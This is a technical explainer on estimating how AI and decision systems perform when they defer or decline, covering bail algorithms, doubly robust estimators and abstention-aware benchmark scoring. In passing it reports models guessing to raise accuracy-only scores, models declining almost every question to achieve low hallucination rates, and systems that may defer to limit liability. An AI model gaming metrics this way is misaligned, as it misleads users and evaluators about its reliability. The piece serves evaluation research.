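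The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. The paper presents it as an illustration of the method, and final results are still to come. The main outcome was a new crime, which occurred in 25% of cases. A needless detention in the example above corresponds here to needless cash bail, which is cash bail imposed on someone who would not have committed a new crime if given a signature bond.

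Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but the trial found no significant change in total errors, harmful releases or needless cash bail.

The PSA never made decisions alone, so researchers could only put bounds on its own performance. A 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues reports that judges' decisions differed from the PSA's recommendation in 284 of the 943 cases without advice. In 195 of those, the PSA would have imposed cash bail where the judge chose a signature bond, so the outcome was available. The other 89, or 9.4% of the 943 cases, were ambiguous because the PSA would have been more lenient. If both kinds of error count equally, the one-group formula gives a range of about 19 points. In the group with advice, 7.4% of cases were ambiguous, for a range of about 15 points. The PSA was easier to evaluate because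 it was usually harsher than the judges when they disagreed.

The PSA alone would have imposed needless cash bail significantly more often than the judges did, while the differences in harmful releases were mostly not significant. Overall, the data favoured the judges when needless cash bail was weighted at least 1.78 times as heavily as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios the result was ambiguous, and the data did not favour the PSA at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

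The published paper concludes that the PSA's decisions were less accurate than the judges'. For new crime, this conclusion is stronger than the overall result supports, because the comparison is inconclusive when both types of error are weighted equally. It is better supported for non-white arrestees, for whom the PSA's total error rate was significantly higher than the judges'. The preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues also found significantly higher total error rates for missed court dates and violent crime.

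The same method can evaluate an algorithm that played no part in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an openly available language model, the PSA's inputs for each arrestee and asked it whether to impose cash bail. Llama 3 would also have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judges, overall and in every subgroup examined. The test used one older model with only the PSA's inputs, so it doesn't show how a newer model would do.

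They also looked for cases in which judges should follow the PSA. They rated each possible rule by the worst result that the missing outcomes allowed. The best rule followed the PSA only when its scores for missing court and committing a new crime were fairly high and it had flagged a risk of violence. This rule improved the worst-case error rate by only 0.4 percentage points. An organisation could use the same test before giving an AI system more authority, and hand over only the kinds of case where the system would do better even under the least favourable assumption about the missing outcomes.

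An important limitation of the framework is that it judges each decision only by what the person would have done on a signature bond. Some people pay cash bail, leave jail and commit a crime anyway. The analysis counts cash bail as the correct decision for them even though it didn't prevent the crime.

### Finding a better rule despite the missing outcomes

Regulators often need to know whether an organisation could replace its current rule with a better one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* studies this for rules that affect two groups of people. One rule beats another if it is at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and better on at least one of these three measures. The *fairness-accuracy frontier* is the set of results that no available rule can beat.

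The paper obtains results for yes-or-no outcomes without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing. These results apply when accuracy is measured by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by whether both groups receive favourable decisions equally often. This fairness measure depends only on the decisions, which are known for everyone, so the missing outcomes affect only the accuracy measure.

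The test counts the current rule as right on every missing outcome. Suppose a lender's current rule makes 120 errors in one group among applicants with known outcomes, while an alternative makes 70. The two rules disagree on 30 applicants whose outcomes are missing. Counting all 30 against the alternative gives it 100 errors, 20 fewer than the current rule. In the other group, the current rule makes 90 known errors and the alternative makes 60, and the rules disagree on 20 applicants whose outcomes are missing. The alternative then has at most 80 errors, 10 fewer than the current rule. If the alternative is also at least as fair, it beats the current rule regardless of what the missing outcomes would have been.

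The paper proves that if the current rule is off the frontier for every possible set of missing outcomes, then a single alternative improves accuracy for both groups in all of those cases. It also shows how to find the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement. If no such alternative exists, the current rule might be on the frontier, but there could still be a better rule that can't be identified without the missing outcomes.

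These theorems require some good and some bad recorded outcomes for every combination of recorded features. A fixed threshold that defers a whole type of case violates this condition. The simple count in the lending example still works, because it needs only the two rules' decisions and the known outcomes. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its statistical test for the case without assumptions and its applications to real data are still in development.

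The paper shows how to locate the frontier exactly for any measure of loss if outcomes are missing at random and positivity holds. An organisation can meet both conditions by using a known random rule, based on recorded features, to decide which cases go ahead.

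## Estimating deferred performance by weighting and modelling

Worst-case bounds are wide because they treat every deferred case as completely unknown. An evaluator who assumes that some committed cases resemble the deferred ones can get a single estimate instead.

Suppose a system handles 500 easy cases and 500 hard ones. It commits far more often on the easy ones.

| | Cases | Committed | Successes | Committed success rate |
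|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 450 | 432 | 96% |
| Hard | 500 | 150 | 105 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 537 | 89.5% |

The system succeeds on 96% of the easy cases it commits to and 70% of the hard ones. Easy cases make up half of all cases but three-quarters of the committed ones, which raises the committed success rate to 89.5%. If the system would do as well on deferred cases as on committed cases of the same difficulty, its overall success rate is the average of 96% and 70%, or 83%.

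But the system may have committed to the hard cases it was best at. If it would succeed on only half of all 500 hard cases, its overall success rate is 73%. It would then have succeeded on 145 of the 350 deferred hard cases, or 41%, and the table above would be the same. Reweighting corrects for the mix of easy and hard cases, but not for differences within the hard group that the recorded features don't capture.

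### The two conditions, stated precisely

Let x stand for the recorded features of a case. Results are missing at random if, for every x:

P(success | x, committed) = P(success | x, deferred)

Success on a deferred case means the system would have succeeded if it had committed. In the example, x is only the label "easy" or "hard", so the condition requires the 70% rate to hold for the 350 deferred hard cases too.

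Positivity requires some number ε above zero such that, for every x that occurs:

P(committed | x) ≥ ε

When both conditions hold, the evaluator can find the success rate of committed cases at each x and average these rates over all cases, including deferred ones. Choe and colleagues prove that this average equals the overall success rate.

**Missing at random holds for a model tested on held-out benchmark data**, because the model has no access to the correct label when it decides to defer. The proof also assumes that the question alone determines the model's answer. The argument fails if the test questions leaked into the training data. Choe and colleagues suggest using private data, such as a hospital's own patient records, to avoid this.

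The proof uses the full question, but an evaluator may have only a label such as "hard". If a model can tell which hard questions it will get right, it will answer those and defer the others, so the condition fails for the label even though it holds for the full question. The condition can also fail for a language model that samples its answers, because the model may give a good answer with high confidence on one attempt at a question and a bad answer with low confidence on the next.

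**The condition often fails when a person bases the decision on information that was not recorded.** Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, give the example of a doctor who can see how much pain a patient is in. If two patients have identical files, the doctor may test only the one in pain, who is also more likely to have the disease, so that patient's result is a poor guide to the untested patient's risk.

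A fixed threshold violates positivity because the system never commits to cases below it. The record therefore has no committed cases similar to the deferred ones to reweight, and any model of success has to extrapolate below the threshold.

Choe and colleagues suggest that regulators could require vendors to give evaluators a version of the system that reveals its withheld answers an agreed share of the time. The vendor could still keep the model private. They worry that companies may use deferral to limit their liability, and cite a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. By their account, the investigation found 16 incidents in which the system handed control to the driver in the last seconds before a crash.

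### Three estimators

Each estimator uses an outcome model, a commitment model, or both. The outcome model, m(x), predicts the success rate of committed cases with features x. The commitment model, e(x), predicts the chance that the system commits on any case with features x.

To use the *outcome model* alone, an evaluator fits it to the committed cases, predicts success for all 1,000 cases and averages the predictions. In the example, this gives 500 × 0.96 + 500 × 0.70 = 830 predicted successes, or 83%.

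*Inverse weighting* uses only the commitment model. It divides each committed success by the chance of commitment, which gives 432 ÷ 0.9 + 105 ÷ 0.3 = 480 + 350 = 830. A random audit uses the same weighting, but here the evaluator has to estimate the chances from the record.

The two methods give the same estimate here because there are only two groups and both models fit them exactly. Real cases have many features. The outcome model, which doesn't use the pattern of deferrals, can then be biased, and inverse weighting can be very noisy because a few cases may have large weights.

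The *doubly robust* estimator combines the two. With n cases, it is:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [ m(x) + (C ÷ e(x)) × (S − m(x)) ]

Here C is 1 for a committed case and 0 for a deferred one, and S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Every case contributes its predicted success rate. Committed cases also contribute the error in that prediction, weighted up to represent similar cases that the system deferred.

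Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts 90% success on hard cases. On its own, it would give 480 + 450 = 930 successes. It predicts 135 successes among the 150 committed hard cases, but only 105 succeeded. Dividing that shortfall of 30 by the 30% chance of commitment gives 100, and subtracting this from 930 gives the correct total of 830. The next table also includes a commitment model that wrongly puts the chance of committing on a hard case at 50%.

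| Error | Outcome model alone | Inverse weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Outcome model wrong | 93% | 83% | 83% |
| Commitment model wrong | 83% | 69% | 83% |
| Both wrong | 93% | 69% | 87% |

The doubly robust estimate is right if either the outcome model or the weighting model is right. When both are wrong, its error depends on the product of their errors. In the last row, the outcome model is 20 points too high on hard cases and the weights are 40% too small, so the product is 8 points on hard cases, or 4 points across all cases.

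Because the two models' errors are multiplied together, the estimator also works with models that learn slowly. The sampling error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so with 10,000 cases it is on the order of 1/100. The error of a flexible machine-learning model may shrink only with the fourth root, which makes it on the order of 1/10. The product of two such errors is on the order of 1/100, so it shrinks about as fast as the sampling error. The theorem of Choe and colleagues requires the product to shrink slightly faster than that. If it does, the usual 95% interval is valid in large samples, and no other estimator can do better in general without further assumptions.

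Models tend to predict the cases they were fitted to better than new cases, so Choe and colleagues use *cross-fitting*. They split the data into parts, fit the models on all but one part, apply them to the part left out, and repeat until every part has been left out once.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid when it is computed once, on a sample of fixed size. If an evaluator checks the estimate every week and stops when it looks good, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. Choe and colleagues also derive a wider interval for continuous monitoring, which remains approximately valid in large samples no matter when the evaluator stops.

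### How the estimators performed

Choe and colleagues compared two simulated classifiers on 2,000 points scattered over a square. Classifier A, described earlier, separated the two classes with the correct straight line, and B used a curve. Each abstained 80% of the time near its own boundary and 20% elsewhere, so every point had at least a 20% chance of an answer.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 55% | 62% |
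| Committed accuracy | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.86 | 0.74 |

B withheld many of its mistakes, so A's lead in the committed scores was less than half its real lead. The researchers repeated the simulation 1,000 times and counted how often each method's 95% interval missed the true difference in overall accuracy. A valid method should miss about 5% of the time.

| Type of model used | Outcome model alone | Inverse weighting | Doubly robust |
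|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Random forest | 64% | 14% | 5% |
| Super learner, which combines several models | 91% | 3% | 5% |

With the super learner, the outcome model's intervals were 0.01 wide on average, but they usually missed the true value. Inverse weighting was accurate enough, with intervals 0.12 wide, and the doubly robust intervals were half as wide.

The linear models failed because each classifier abstained in a band around its boundary, and a linear model can't represent a band. Both component models were wrong, so the doubly robust intervals missed the true value every time. They did worse than the inverse weighting intervals because they were narrower. The name "doubly robust" is misleading if an evaluator takes it to mean that the choice of models doesn't matter.

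The method also needed reasonable overlap. When Choe and colleagues lowered the minimum chance of an answer below 20%, the intervals began to miss the true value more than 5% of the time, even with flexible models. In the main simulation they also capped the estimated chance of abstention at its true maximum, which they knew because they had set it. An evaluator of a real system would have to guess the cap.

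They then used the doubly robust estimator in three comparisons of image classifiers on the 5,000 CIFAR-100 pictures described earlier, and checked the results against the withheld predictions. The scores are again Brier scores on which 1 is perfect.

| What differed between the two classifiers | True difference in overall score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Only the confidence threshold, 0.8 or 0.5 | 0 | −0.005 to 0.018 |
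| Only the rule for random abstention | 0 | −0.014 to 0.008 |
| The predictor | −0.029 | −0.051 to −0.028 |

In the threshold comparison, the stricter version's higher committed score came entirely from its threshold, and the interval correctly included zero. This is limited evidence that the method works, because fixed thresholds violate positivity. Choe and colleagues explain that the two versions withheld many of the same pictures and had similar scores on the ones they withheld, so the errors largely cancelled in the difference. They would not have cancelled in an estimate of one version's overall score.

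The comparison of random rules met the positivity condition, since each rule had a 20% to 80% chance of abstaining on any picture. One rule was more cautious, so it had a higher committed score and lower coverage. The interval again included zero.

Both classifiers in the comparison used the same random rule. One was overconfident and so answered more often, but its overall score was worse, 0.758 against 0.787. The interval for the difference correctly excluded zero, although the true difference was close to its upper end.

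These are single tests on one set of images, under favourable conditions. The outcome and commitment models used image features from the same network as the classifiers under evaluation. An outside evaluator of a commercial service would need to get suitable features elsewhere.

### When experts almost always make the same decision

People can break positivity too. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out that expertise can cause this. If every doctor can rule out a disease in certain patients, none of those patients will have a test result. Legal rules have the same effect. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

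Their remedy is to treat consistent expert decisions as if they were outcomes:

1. Train a model to predict the human decision, which is on record for every case.
2. Find the cases where the predicted chance of the decision that reveals an outcome is below a low limit, such as 5%.
3. Fill in the missing outcome for those cases with the one the experts evidently expected.
4. Use inverse weighting for the remaining cases.

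This assumes that experts are right when they agree. It can fill gaps in positivity, but it doesn't correct for unrecorded information. If hidden facts lead experts to different decisions on cases that look alike, a model can't predict those decisions with near certainty. The results for those cases are therefore not filled in, and weighting them still requires results to be missing at random.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tried the method on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decided which calls to investigate, and the outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. Filling in outcomes did not change how well the model ranked cases overall, probably because the workers rarely rejected a call with near certainty. It did help on an altered version of the data, constructed so that every rejected call was harmless. On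 that version, a model trained only on investigated calls had a serious weakness that showed up only when the test data included the rejected calls.

A near-certain prediction could also reflect the habits of one worker who handles most of one type of call. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, check for this by estimating how much each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. They fill in an outcome only if the prediction doesn't depend on one or a few experts.

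They tested this version on simulated triage decisions by 20 experts in an emergency department. The simulations mainly concerned a different problem, in which the recorded outcome doesn't capture everything that matters, but they also show what happens when the core assumption fails. Using the experts' decisions raised the model's AUROC from about 0.80 to 0.86 when the experts were highly accurate on the patients they agreed about, but lowered it from about 0.80 to 0.60 when all of them turned away every woman. The decisions alone can't show whether experts agree because of knowledge or shared prejudice.

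On the hotline data, the 2021 method got better at identifying families who were later offered services or whose reported problems a social worker confirmed, and it remained good at predicting placements outside the home. But these predictions could be tested only on investigated calls, so the results are not evidence that the filled-in outcomes were correct.

Evaluating AI systems by expert consistency tends to favour systems that agree with human experts. Suppose loan officers refuse all 100 applicants with a recent bankruptcy, and the evaluator therefore records all 100 as defaults. An AI system that would lend to 20 of them is marked wrong on those 20, even if all 20 would have repaid.

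### Modelling what the files leave out

In Balachandar and colleagues' model, a patient's risk of disease depends on recorded features and on an unrecorded factor, such as visible pain. The chance of being tested rises with that risk and can also depend on other things, such as screening policy or poor access to health care. Because the unrecorded factor affects both the risk of disease and the chance of being tested, untested patients in the model can be healthier than tested patients with the same recorded features.

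One special case is equivalent to Heckman's model from the 1970s. Without outside information, that model can separate the hidden factor from everything else only through the assumed shape of its equations. Balachandar and colleagues therefore add two *domain constraints*, facts or assumptions based on knowledge of the field.

The *prevalence constraint* uses a known rate of disease in the whole population. In a study of breast cancer, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and about 3% of those women received a cancer diagnosis. Published statistics suggested a rate of 2% among all women. The rate x among untested women must then satisfy 0.51 × 3% + 0.49 × x = 2%, so x is about 1%. This estimate is sensitive to the published figure. If that figure were 2.5%, x would be about 2%.

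The *expertise constraint* assumes that certain features affect testing only through the risk of disease. For example, height may be related to cancer risk, but among women with the same risk, doctors should be no more likely to test taller ones. The researchers didn't apply this constraint to age, genetic risk, race or deprivation, which could plausibly affect testing in other ways.

On simulated data, both constraints generally made the estimates more accurate and more precise. But the simulations followed the model's assumptions, so they don't show how it performs when those assumptions are wrong.

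The breast cancer study used data on 54,746 younger women from UK Biobank, a large health database. Among tested women, 6.0% of those in the highest fifth of predicted risk had a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1.8% in the lowest fifth. Among untested women who returned for a later visit, the figures were 4.1% and 1.6%. These later diagnoses suggest the model could rank untested women by risk. They are weaker evidence about the level of risk, because they cover a later period and only the women who returned.

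The researchers also checked their estimates of the hidden factor against family history of breast cancer, which they had deliberately left out of the model. Of the women with the highest estimates, 15.6% had a family history, compared with 7.5% of those with the lowest.

Without the prevalence constraint, the model's estimates of cancer risk rose and then fell with age, which contradicts medical evidence. Women in Britain are not routinely invited for screening until they are 50, so younger women who had a mammogram were unusually likely to have cancer. The constraint kept the model from assigning a similar risk to untested young women.

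A known total can be just as useful for evaluating an AI system. Suppose that, in the original record, the AI system recommended paying all 1,000 refunds, a permission system held back 400, and 30 of the 600 refunds paid were fraudulent. If a reliable outside source puts fraud at 12% of all requests, then 120 requests were fraudulent, including 90 of the 400 held back. The AI system was right on 310 of those 400, or 77.5%, and on 88% overall. If it had recommended paying only some of the 400, the total would not be enough, and the evaluator would need a model of which requests were fraudulent.

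### Checks on the estimate

**Overlap.** The evaluator should first check how often the system committed on each kind of case. Suppose 100 of the 500 hard cases involve a foreign currency, and the system deferred all of them. The committed hard cases can represent at most the other 400. If outcomes are missing at random among the remaining 900 cases, the system would succeed on 480 of the 500 easy cases and 280 of the 400 hard ones. The foreign-currency cases could all fail or all succeed, so the overall rate is between 76% and 86%. Dropping those 100 cases would give a single figure of 84.4%, but only for the other 900.

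**Extreme weights.** Even when positivity holds, a low chance of commitment can make the estimate too variable to be useful. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, note that weighting and doubly robust methods are sensitive to low chances, which often arise when people follow threshold-like rules, such as a doctor ordering a test only for patients with certain symptoms. By their formula, lowering the minimum chance from 10% to 1% can increase the variance about ninefold.

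In the opening example, each committed hard case has a weight of 3.3, so changing one result moves the overall estimate by a third of a percentage point. If the system had committed on only 10 of the 500 hard cases, each would have a weight of 50, and one result would move the estimate by 5 points. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but brings back the original bias. With 7 successes in those 10 cases and a cap of 5, the weighted average would be about 94% instead of 83%.

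The evaluator should also check that the weighted committed cases look like the full set. If new accounts make up 30% of all cases but only 12% of the weighted ones, the commitment model does not fully account for the system's tendency to defer on new accounts.

**A hidden factor.** No check of the recorded features can prove that results are missing at random, but the evaluator can calculate how badly the assumption would have to fail to change the conclusion. Suppose deferred cases would succeed less often than committed cases with the same features. Then:

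overall success rate = weighted estimate − deferred share × average shortfall

| Average shortfall on deferred cases | Overall success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 83% |
| 10 points | 79% |
| 20 points | 75% |
| 25 points | 73% |

The last row matches the failure described at the start of this section. If the organisation requires 80%, the system misses that target once the shortfall exceeds 7.5 points.

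To judge whether such a shortfall is plausible, the evaluator can leave out a feature known to matter and see how far the estimate moves. Without the easy and hard labels, the estimate would be 89.5%, which is 6.5 points above the 83% obtained with them. If leaving out a hidden factor inflated the estimate by half as much, accounting for that factor would lower the 83% to just under 80%.

A small random audit of deferred cases gives more direct evidence. If the system is as reliable on deferred hard cases as on committed ones, it should be right on about 28 of 40 randomly chosen deferred hard cases, and chance alone would rarely bring that below 22. If it is right on only 17, the evaluator should reject the 83% estimate and use the audit to estimate performance on deferred hard cases.

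## Scoring language models that may decline to answer

When a language model declines a benchmark question, only its answer is missing. An evaluator who can run the model again can get that answer rather than estimate it by weighting or modelling. But many published scores come from a single run in which the model was free to decline, so readers have to work out how much they can learn from those scores.

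### Two accuracies for the same model

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last follows from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate (declined ÷ all questions) | 52% | 1% |
| Share correct of all questions | 22% | 24% |
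| Silent failure rate (wrong ÷ all questions) | 26% | 75% |
| Share correct of attempted questions | 22 ÷ 48 = 46% | 24 ÷ 99 = 24% |

The abstention rate is one minus coverage, and the committed success rate is the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Most leaderboards define accuracy as the share of all questions answered correctly. The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on accuracy, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

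Neither accuracy is the overall success rate. The share of all questions answered correctly is the lower of the two worst-case bounds on that rate, because it counts every declined question as a failure. If both models had answered every question, gpt-5-thinking-mini could have got anywhere from 22% to 74% right, while o4-mini would have got 24% or 25%.

The newer model would therefore be ahead if it could correctly answer about 6% of the questions it declined. That is plausible but not certain, because models in the forced-answer tests described earlier succeeded on 1% to 14% of the tasks they would have declined.

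### Why counting only correct answers rewards guessing

OpenAI illustrates the problem with a model that is asked for someone's birthday and lacks the answer. A random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while declining to answer scores zero. If wrong answers are not penalized, guessing can only raise the score.

The SimpleQA figures show that guessing can raise a model's accuracy ranking even when few of the guesses are right. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had guessed on the 52% of questions it declined and got one in 20 of those right, its accuracy would have risen from 22% to 24.6%, putting it ahead of o4-mini. Its silent failure rate would also have risen, from 26% to about 75%, the same as o4-mini's.

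OpenAI argues that leaderboards based on accuracy alone lead developers to build models that guess. The incentive follows from the scoring rule, since a guess may earn a point and declining to answer never does. The table is weaker evidence that scoring caused the difference between these two models, because they may differ in many other ways.

Asking a model to decline when it doesn't know the answer may not be enough either. *Why language models hallucinate*, the paper that OpenAI's post summarises, describes a test in which an open-source model was asked for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

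### How a penalty sets a confidence threshold

OpenAI's remedy is to penalise confident errors more heavily than declining to answer. The right penalty depends on how sure a model should be before it answers.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses λ points. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − λ(1 − p) points from answering. This is above zero when p is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ). So if an evaluator wants answers only when the model's confidence is above a threshold t, the penalty should be:

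λ = t ÷ (1 − t)

| Threshold for answering | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |

This is Chow's rule on a different scale. The earlier example, in which an error costs $100 and a deferral costs $20, corresponds to a threshold of 80% and a penalty of 4.

OpenAI notes that some standardised exams have long used negative marking, while others have given partial credit for blanks. The two methods can be made equivalent. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a blank earns t and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering again raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. Subtracting t from the score on every question and dividing by 1 − t turns this into the penalty scheme, so both schemes rank any set of models in the same order.

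On SimpleQA, a very small penalty for wrong answers reverses the ranking. If each wrong answer loses λ points, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26λ per 100 questions and o4-mini scores 24 − 75λ, so gpt-5-thinking-mini, the newer model, leads once λ exceeds about 0.04. With a penalty of 1 point, they score −4 and −51. A program that declined every question would score zero and beat both, because both models were wrong on more than half of the questions they attempted.

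These recalculated scores are slightly unfair because the models' instructions didn't mention the penalty of 1. Without that information, a model decides whether to answer using whatever threshold it learned in training, so its score depends partly on how close that threshold is to t. A fair test has to state the penalty in the instructions.

No single penalty for errors suits every task. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis argues in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that models should never make up facts, but that it is useful for them to attempt other work, such as coding a new feature, even when they might fail. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails, whereas someone who asks for the date of an event often has no quick way to check the answer.

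### AA-Omniscience and its three leaders

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. It has three main metrics:

- *Accuracy* is the share correct of all questions.
- The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which includes wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions.
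- The *index* gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, on a scale from −100 to 100. This is a penalty of 1, so answering pays above 50% confidence.

When Artificial Analysis launched the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark in November 2025, each metric had a different leader. This was still true on its leaderboard in April 2026 and September 2026.

| | Highest index | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
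|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4 | Claude 4.5 Haiku, under 30% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |

Accuracy rewards guessing, as already described, whereas the hallucination rate rewards declining, so a model that declines every question scores a perfect 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, answered at most 1% of all questions wrongly. It probably also answered few correctly, because Artificial Analysis found that larger models tend to answer more factual questions correctly. That would mean it declined most of the questions. If it answered 5% of the questions correctly, it attempted only about 6% of them.

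A low error rate may also be easier to achieve for a model with very little knowledge. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has no knowledge of Māori can simply decline to answer, while a model with some knowledge of it has to determine how confident it is.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 30 ÷ (30 + 30) = 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines 10. It makes no new mistakes, but its hallucination rate rises to 30 ÷ (30 + 10) = 75%.

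The index avoids both of these problems, but it builds in a 50% threshold that may not suit the user. A model that answers every question and gets half of them right also scores zero, the same as a model that never answers. When the index launched in 2025, only three models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have ranked fourth.

Small differences in the index mean little. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 44 to 43. If the 6,000 questions are a random sample of the questions that matter, the margin of error on each score is about two points. GPT-6 Astra itself scored 44 at one effort setting and 43 at a higher one.

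### Reconstructing the missing accuracy

The three metrics do not include the share of attempted questions answered correctly, but readers can calculate it from accuracy and the index. The index is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so subtracting the index from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. Dividing accuracy by the sum of accuracy and the share of wrong answers then gives the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This calculation treats partial answers as declined, which matters little if they are rare.

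In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20, so it was wrong on 37% of all questions and right on 57 ÷ (57 + 37) = 61% of those it attempted. Claude Opus 4.7 had an index of 26. It was not among the three most accurate entries, the third of which scored 56%, so its accuracy was at most 56%. The table shows what follows if its accuracy was 56% or 50%.

| | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 at 56% | Opus 4.7 at 50% |
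|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, of all questions | 37% | 30% | 24% |
| Declined | 6% | 14% | 26% |
| Correct, of attempted questions | 61% | 65% | 68% |
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 68% | 48% |
| Possible accuracy if it had answered everything | 57–63% | 56–70% | 50–76% |

Opus 4.7 was right on at least about 65% of the questions it attempted, and on more if its accuracy was lower than 56%. So GPT-5.5 answered more of all the questions correctly, but Opus 4.7 was right more often when it attempted an answer. The two ranges in the last row overlap, so we can't tell from these figures which model knows more.

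In the fourth row, GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% means that when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time instead of declining. Readers can easily mistake this rate for the share of its answers that were wrong, which was 39%.

The September leaders are closer together. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43, so it was right on about 74% of the questions it attempted. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was at most 65%, so by the same calculation it was right on at least about 76% of those it attempted.

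### What a penalty does not repair

Penalizing wrong answers corrects the incentive, because a model that accurately estimates its chance of being right then scores best by answering when that chance is above the threshold and declining when it is below. If the penalty matches how much a wrong answer harms a user, the score also measures how useful the model's answers are to that user under its current rule for declining.

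A score that subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer does not measure how much a model knows. Suppose that gpt-5-thinking-mini, which had 22 right and 26 wrong answers per 100 questions, became better at recognising its mistakes without learning any new facts. It might then withhold 20 of its 48 answers, 18 of them wrong, and end up with 20 right and 8 wrong. If it instead learned new facts and still answered 48 questions, it might get 30 right and 18 wrong. With a penalty of 1, either change raises the score from −4 to 12.

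A penalty can also make the measurement problem worse. If it teaches models to decline more often, evaluators will see less of what those models would have answered. Because o4-mini answered almost everything, its overall success rate is known to within one point. The more careful gpt-5-thinking-mini declined more often, so its overall rate could fall anywhere in a range 52 points wide.

The remedy is to run the test twice. In one run, the model may decline to answer, and the instructions state the penalty for a wrong answer. In the other, it must answer every question, and the evaluator counts only correct answers. Accuracy is a sound measure in the second run because every model has to guess when it doesn't know, so caution can't lower its score. A model may answer differently when it is required to answer than when it chooses to, so the earlier check on committed cases applies here too.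 If the questions are multiple choice, the evaluator should also report the score expected from random guessing.

OpenAI wants the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because it argues that a few extra tests of uncertainty would have little effect alongside hundreds that reward guessing. That is reasonable for shaping incentives, but someone choosing between two models still needs the second run.

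### A risk-coverage curve from ten answers

An evaluator who requires an answer to every question can also work out how the model would have done at other levels of coverage. A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, against coverage. The evaluator ranks the answers from most to least confident, then calculates the error rate for the top answer, the top two, the top three and so on.

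Suppose two models, A and B, each answer ten questions. Model A gets seven right. Its mistakes are its most confident answer and its two least confident ones. Model B gets six right, and its mistakes are its fourth to seventh most confident answers.

| Coverage | A: answer added | A: selective risk | A: silent failure rate | B: answer added | B: selective risk | B: silent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
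| 10% | wrong | 100% | 10% | right | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | right | 50% | 10% | right | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | right | 33% | 10% | right | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | right | 25% | 10% | wrong | 25% | 10% |
| 50% | right | 20% | 10% | wrong | 40% | 20% |
| 60% | right | 17% | 10% | wrong | 50% | 30% |
| 70% | right | 14% | 10% | wrong | 57% | 40% |
| 80% | right | 12.5% | 10% | right | 50% | 40% |
| 90% | wrong | 22% | 20% | right | 44% | 40% |
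| 100% | wrong | 30% | 30% | right | 40% | 40% |

A's curve starts at 100%, falls to 12.5% at 80% coverage, and ends at 30%. B's starts at zero, climbs to 57%, and ends at 40%. Each curve ends at one minus the overall success rate. An organisation that tolerates a selective risk of up to 15% could accept eight of A's answers but only three of B's.

Unless the model is required to answer every question, its risk-coverage curve stops at the share of questions it chooses to answer. For gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, the curve would end at 48% coverage and 54% selective risk.

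To rank the answers, the evaluator needs a confidence figure for each one, and can get it by asking the model to state one. If a model states 90% for 400 of its answers, no threshold can separate them, so the whole group should add a single point to the curve. Plotting the result the model achieved when it chose what to decline is also useful, because a point above the curve means the model would have made fewer mistakes at the same coverage by declining its least confident answers.

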